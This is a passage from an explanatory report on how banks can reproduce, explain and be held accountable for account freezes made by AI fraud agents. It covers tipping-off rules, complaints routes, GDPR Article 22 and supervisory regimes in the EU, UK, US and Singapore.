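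One of them is the applicant mentioned earlier, whose score moved by 0.0092. The old version scored him at 0.5580 and denied him credit, because the limit was 0.55. The new version scored him at 0.5488 and referred him to a person. A bank that kept only the new version would tell him it couldn't reproduce his denial, and any reasons it generated would explain the new version's referral instead of the denial he received.

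Han had kept the old version, which reproduced the denial in all ten runs. That version also made it possible to test the stated reasons for the denial. Changing each of three factors in turn brought the score below 0.55, as those reasons implied.

A bank can preserve a conventional fraud model because the file is small and the bank often owns it. For an AI agent, Han recommends keeping the model, the exact tool replies, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents and the thresholds. If a supplier won't release an old version, the bank can run an open model on its own computers or give the agent less authority.

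The bank could also keep the language model out of the last step. The agent could fill in a short form with facts such as "new SIM card today" and "new phone", each with its source, and ordinary code could turn the form into a decision. Years later, the bank could rerun that code exactly, even if the supplier had withdrawn the language model. It still couldn't replay the agent's choice of what to look up, so it would have to rely on the stored text for that. But it could tell Anna with confidence whether her account would have stayed open without the new SIM card.

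### Giving reasons without revealing a report

Sometimes a bank knows why it froze an account but is not allowed to tell the customer. If it suspects money laundering, it may have to report the customer to the authorities, and telling her about the report could help a criminal hide the money. According to Aldridge and Krawciw, a bank in the United States must file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of detecting the facts, or 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect, and must not reveal the report to its subject. UK law makes it a crime for bank staff to disclose a report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation, punishable by up to two years in prison. EU law has a similar ban.

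The ban covers less than banks tell many customers it does. American rules protect the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but facts don't become secret just because the bank included them in a report. The bank can generally tell Anna that her account is restricted, which payments have failed, what documents it needs, when it will contact her again and how to complain. It can usually mention the login from a new phone, which she needs to know about. It can't say that it has reported her, or that it is waiting for the authorities' consent to release her money.

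Withholding reasons can also suggest to a customer that the bank has reported them. Suppose the bank has reported 5% of the customers whose accounts it freezes, and it withholds its reasons from 90% of the reported customers and 10% of the others. A customer who gets no reason then has about a 32% chance of having been reported, up from 5%. A criminal who knew these rates would have much stronger grounds to suspect a report after being refused a reason.

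To address that problem, the software that writes to customers should have no access to reports. It would draw its reasons from a list that specialists have approved for disclosure, and would write the same message whether or not a report exists. This is better than refusing to give anyone a reason, which would solve the problem but leave the other 95% of customers with nothing to challenge. Some facts, such as a suspicion about where a customer's deposits came from, would reveal too much on their own, so a specialist should decide what to say in those cases.

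The separation matters more for an agent than for a printed letter, because a customer can ask an agent the same thing in many ways. An agent that answers "Have you reported me?" carefully may still be careless when asked "Would it help if I called the police myself?" The bank can test the agent by running the same conversations with and without a report on file and checking whether the answers differ.

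The decision record needs the same separation. Aldridge and Krawciw note that the agent's output and reasoning may become part of the evidence for a report, which limits who may read them. The staff member who takes Anna's call should therefore see the approved reasons, and only investigators should see the rest.

### Complaints, ombudsmen and compensation

When a UK or EU bank refuses a payment, the law normally requires it to give the reason if possible and to explain how the customer can correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. Correcting the mistake is the quickest remedy. If the phone company was wrong about the SIM card, Anna needs someone at the bank who can check and lift the freeze, and she shouldn't have to make a formal complaint first.

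If that fails, she can complain. A bank in the UK or the EU has 15 business days to answer a complaint about its payment services, or up to 35 in exceptional circumstances. In the UK, she can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free. If she accepts its final decision, the bank must comply. EU countries have their own dispute bodies, whose powers vary.

The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, so it can award money for distress and for losses beyond the charges and interest covered by the rules on delayed payments. Anna might recover what she lost when the roofer gave her slot to someone else, if she can show that the bank caused the loss. She has to be able to wait, though, since even 15 business days is three weeks.

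Under data-protection law, she can also ask for a copy of her personal data. The bank must normally supply it within a month, although it may withhold material if disclosing it would prejudice the detection of crime. She can claim compensation if the bank harmed her by breaking that law. A wrongful freeze isn't automatically a breach, since a bank can process data lawfully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

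The United States has no national ombudsman that can order a bank to pay a customer. A customer there can complain to the bank's supervisor or sue, subject to the terms of her account. Deadlines in consumer law therefore matter more than they would in a country with such an ombudsman.

### Does a disputed decline start the American clock?

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, sets deadlines for investigating errors that customers report. Aldridge and Krawciw claim that these deadlines also apply when a customer disputes an agent's decision to decline or hold a payment. They put the final deadline at 45 days, so if they are right, a bank that discovers on day 30 that its agent exceeded a limit may have only 15 days left to finish investigating.

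The claim goes further than their own description of the rule, which they say covers a customer's assertion of an unauthorised or erroneous transfer. When a bank declines a payment, no transfer takes place, so they would need to show that a refusal or delay is itself an error under the regulation, and they don't. American law also treats a bank's failure to make a transfer separately, making the bank liable for damage in some cases.

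The position is clearer when money has left the account. If a thief takes Anna's savings and the bank then freezes her account, the bank must still investigate her report of the theft, because it concerns an unauthorised transfer. Bank of America's filter, described earlier, rejected reports of this kind.

A bank can handle disputes over declines and holds without settling that question. It can record the date of each dispute and aim to resolve it within ten business days, the regulation's deadline for an initial result. This takes little work if the decision record is complete, because most of the investigation consists of reading it.

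### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This very likely covers a two-week freeze on someone's only account, but probably not a 15-minute hold on a concert ticket. The EU's highest court hasn't ruled on such a freeze.

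The article allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them and protects her interests. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise. But a law that requires banks to monitor payments doesn't obviously authorise software to freeze accounts without human involvement. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let Anna give her side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

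Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the customer's position. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. By the same reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores could be responsible under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank freezes accounts largely because of those scores.

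In the other case, from February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It said one way to explain the decision could be to show how far different data would have changed the result. If the scoring company claims trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh them against the customer's rights.

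A bank can't give that kind of explanation once it has lost the old system. To tell Anna that she would have kept her account if her phone number hadn't moved, the bank has to rerun the November decision on the November system with that one fact changed. If it uses the March system instead, the answer may be wrong.

The UK has loosened the rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell customers about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply when the decision had no "meaningful human involvement".

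Anna's bank might argue that the officer's approval makes the freeze a human decision, but that depends on what the officer did in those two minutes. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. An officer who opens the login records and sometimes says no is meaningfully involved, but one who approves nearly every request after reading a two-line summary probably isn't. The bank should therefore record what each officer looked at.

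American federal law gives customers no general right of this kind. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but that rule doesn't help most customers whose bank has blocked a transfer from their own account.

### Who answers to supervisors

In all four jurisdictions below, the bank remains responsible for an agent it bought from a vendor. The jurisdictions differ in how specific their rules are and whether a supervisor can enforce those rules directly.

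| | Binding force | Coverage of fraud agents | Suppliers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding law | Not a high-risk use under the AI Act, but within operational-resilience law | Required contract terms, and direct oversight of critical suppliers | No prominent case about an agent |
| UK | Binding rules | Covered by general duties | The bank must supervise them, and critical ones can face direct oversight | Fines for a bank and a manager after a failed technology project |
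| US | Guidance isn't enforceable, but consumer law is | Outside the 2026 model guidance, inside a framework for examiners | Examiners may check contracts and notice of changes | Consumer-law orders over older filters |
| Singapore | Guidelines aren't law, but affect supervision | All forms of AI | The bank must assess and plan for them | Restrictions on a bank after outages |

#### The European Union

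The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. The Act's high-risk requirements for automatic logs and human oversight therefore don't apply to a bank's fraud agent. Customers affected by the agent's decisions also don't get the explanation that the Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions.

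The exclusion makes little difference to payments. An agent that decides whether to send Anna's transfer isn't assessing whether she would repay a loan, so it would fall outside the credit category anyway. The exclusion matters more when a lender checks a loan application for fraud. Even with the exclusion, using the agent's findings to help set Anna's credit limit could be high-risk. A separate rule in the Act generally requires an agent that questions customers to make clear that it is an AI.

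DORA, the operational-resilience law, covers the agent as technology, regardless of what it decides. It makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. The bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers, and its contracts for important functions must include rights to inspect the supplier and a way to leave. European authorities can also oversee critical suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. DORA requires banks to record and recover from system failures, but if an agent wrongly freezes Anna's account while running normally, that may not count as a failure.

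#### The United Kingdom

The UK relies on general duties and named managers. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each large area of a bank has a senior manager who is answerable for it. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine the manager personally if they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, and the manager can't blame the agent. Reasonable steps could include reading the figures on wrongful freezes and limiting the agent's authority when the records are poor.

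Banks and their executives can be held responsible for how they oversee suppliers, as the TSB case shows. In 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised the outsourcing. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that let a supplier change its fraud agent without testing the change would face much the same questions.

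The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to support retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A freeze that nobody can lift over a weekend is foreseeable harm. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty, but the ombudsman can take the Duty into account when deciding a complaint. The FCA also fined Starling Bank £29 million in 2024 for weak controls on financial crime, after an automated screening system had checked customers against only part of the sanctions list. A bank that worries mainly about such fines has a reason to block too much.

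#### The United States

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces the joint guidance of April 2026 described earlier. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical basis, such as a simple rule that holds large payments. Supervisors can't criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance.

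The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management expectations still apply to agents. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors can still criticise a bank if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that partly fills this gap. The framework uses the government's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence", and names payments and fraud detection among the uses it covers. It bases the level of control on the consequences of failure. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

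Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds, but not those that place them, among the uses likely to get closer attention. An agent that wrongly freezes an account can do as much harm as one that wrongly lifts a freeze. The framework's general test should still cover agents that place freezes, because the test considers the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the action. In Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the most critical of four tiers is for systems with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances. An agent that could freeze accounts on its own seems to belong in that tier.

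The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations and some foreign banks' branches. A state-chartered bank generally answers instead to its state and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

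According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, examiners may look at whether a supplier must notify the bank of important changes to its model, whether the bank can see what the supplier's agents are doing, and who bears the cost if a model's mistake harms customers. Greenberg Traurig adds that a bank may depend on an AI company it has no contract with, because its supplier built a product on that company's model. The bank remains accountable for that arrangement too.

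American regulators are trying to lighten the general rules on suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal, open for comment until 16 November 2026, to replace 2023 guidance that the agencies said banks had applied too broadly. The new text would let banks accept some remaining risk where they have few alternative suppliers. That is realistic for a small bank that can't negotiate with a large AI company, but it could leave the bank with an agent whose past decisions it can't reproduce.

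#### Singapore

Breaking the October 2026 guidelines from MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, isn't an offence, but how well a bank follows them can affect how MAS assesses the bank's risks.

MAS can back its advice with strong powers. After repeated failures of online banking and payments at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, it made the bank hold extra capital and in November 2023 barred it for six months from new business ventures and non-essential technology changes. A similar ban on changes would hurt a bank that retrains its fraud agent every week. But MAS, like the regulators in the TSB case, acted because services had broken down, which is much easier to see than an agent that runs smoothly but blocks the wrong people.

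### Is existing law enough?

Before the OCC published its framework, Patrick Harker argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have the tools they need to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley similarly argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks must deal with the risks even without specific guidance.

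The enforcement record gives some support to the case for general duties. US authorities acted against Bank of America and Wells Fargo over automated freezes under general consumer law, without needing to decide whether a filter counted as AI. General duties also remain applicable as technology changes, whereas a detailed rule about temperature settings, for example, would already be obsolete for any bank that uses Claude Opus 5.

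American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* disagrees, arguing that the April guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The growth started from a low base and covers every industry, so it is weak evidence about banks' fraud agents. The insurance gap is more relevant, because a bank that wrongly froze thousands of accounts might have to pay the compensation itself.

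Existing law seems adequate for holding a bank liable for a wrongful freeze, but it is weaker at ensuring that anyone can prove the freeze was wrong. An agent's mistakes are harder to trace than those of Bank of America's filter, and neither the OCC's framework nor the EU's exclusion for fraud detection requires a bank to keep records good enough to replay the agent's decision. General duties to keep records and give customers explanations help, but they don't cover what a bank must do when its supplier withdraws the old model.

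If many banks come to rely on the same few fraud agents, one supplier's update could make old decisions harder to reproduce across much of the industry. Mortgage lending has shown this kind of concentration. Han examined 24.4 million American mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two systems had evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated decisions each year. More than a third of lenders relied on a single system for over 99% of theirs. The data doesn't show that any lender has lost the ability to reproduce its decisions.

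A narrow rule would close most of the gap without prescribing how banks build their agents. It could require a bank to keep enough evidence to reconstruct each freeze until the customer can no longer complain about it. It could also require the bank to report how many freezes were wrong and how long those lasted. A bank that couldn't meet these requirements could still use the agent to investigate, but a person would have to examine the evidence and make the decision.

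The rule would be hardest for small banks, which have the least power to make a supplier keep old versions. Regulators could reduce that burden by putting part of the duty on suppliers, for instance by requiring them to keep each version available for replay for a fixed period. DORA and the UK's powers over critical suppliers could be a starting point, but both focus on keeping services running.
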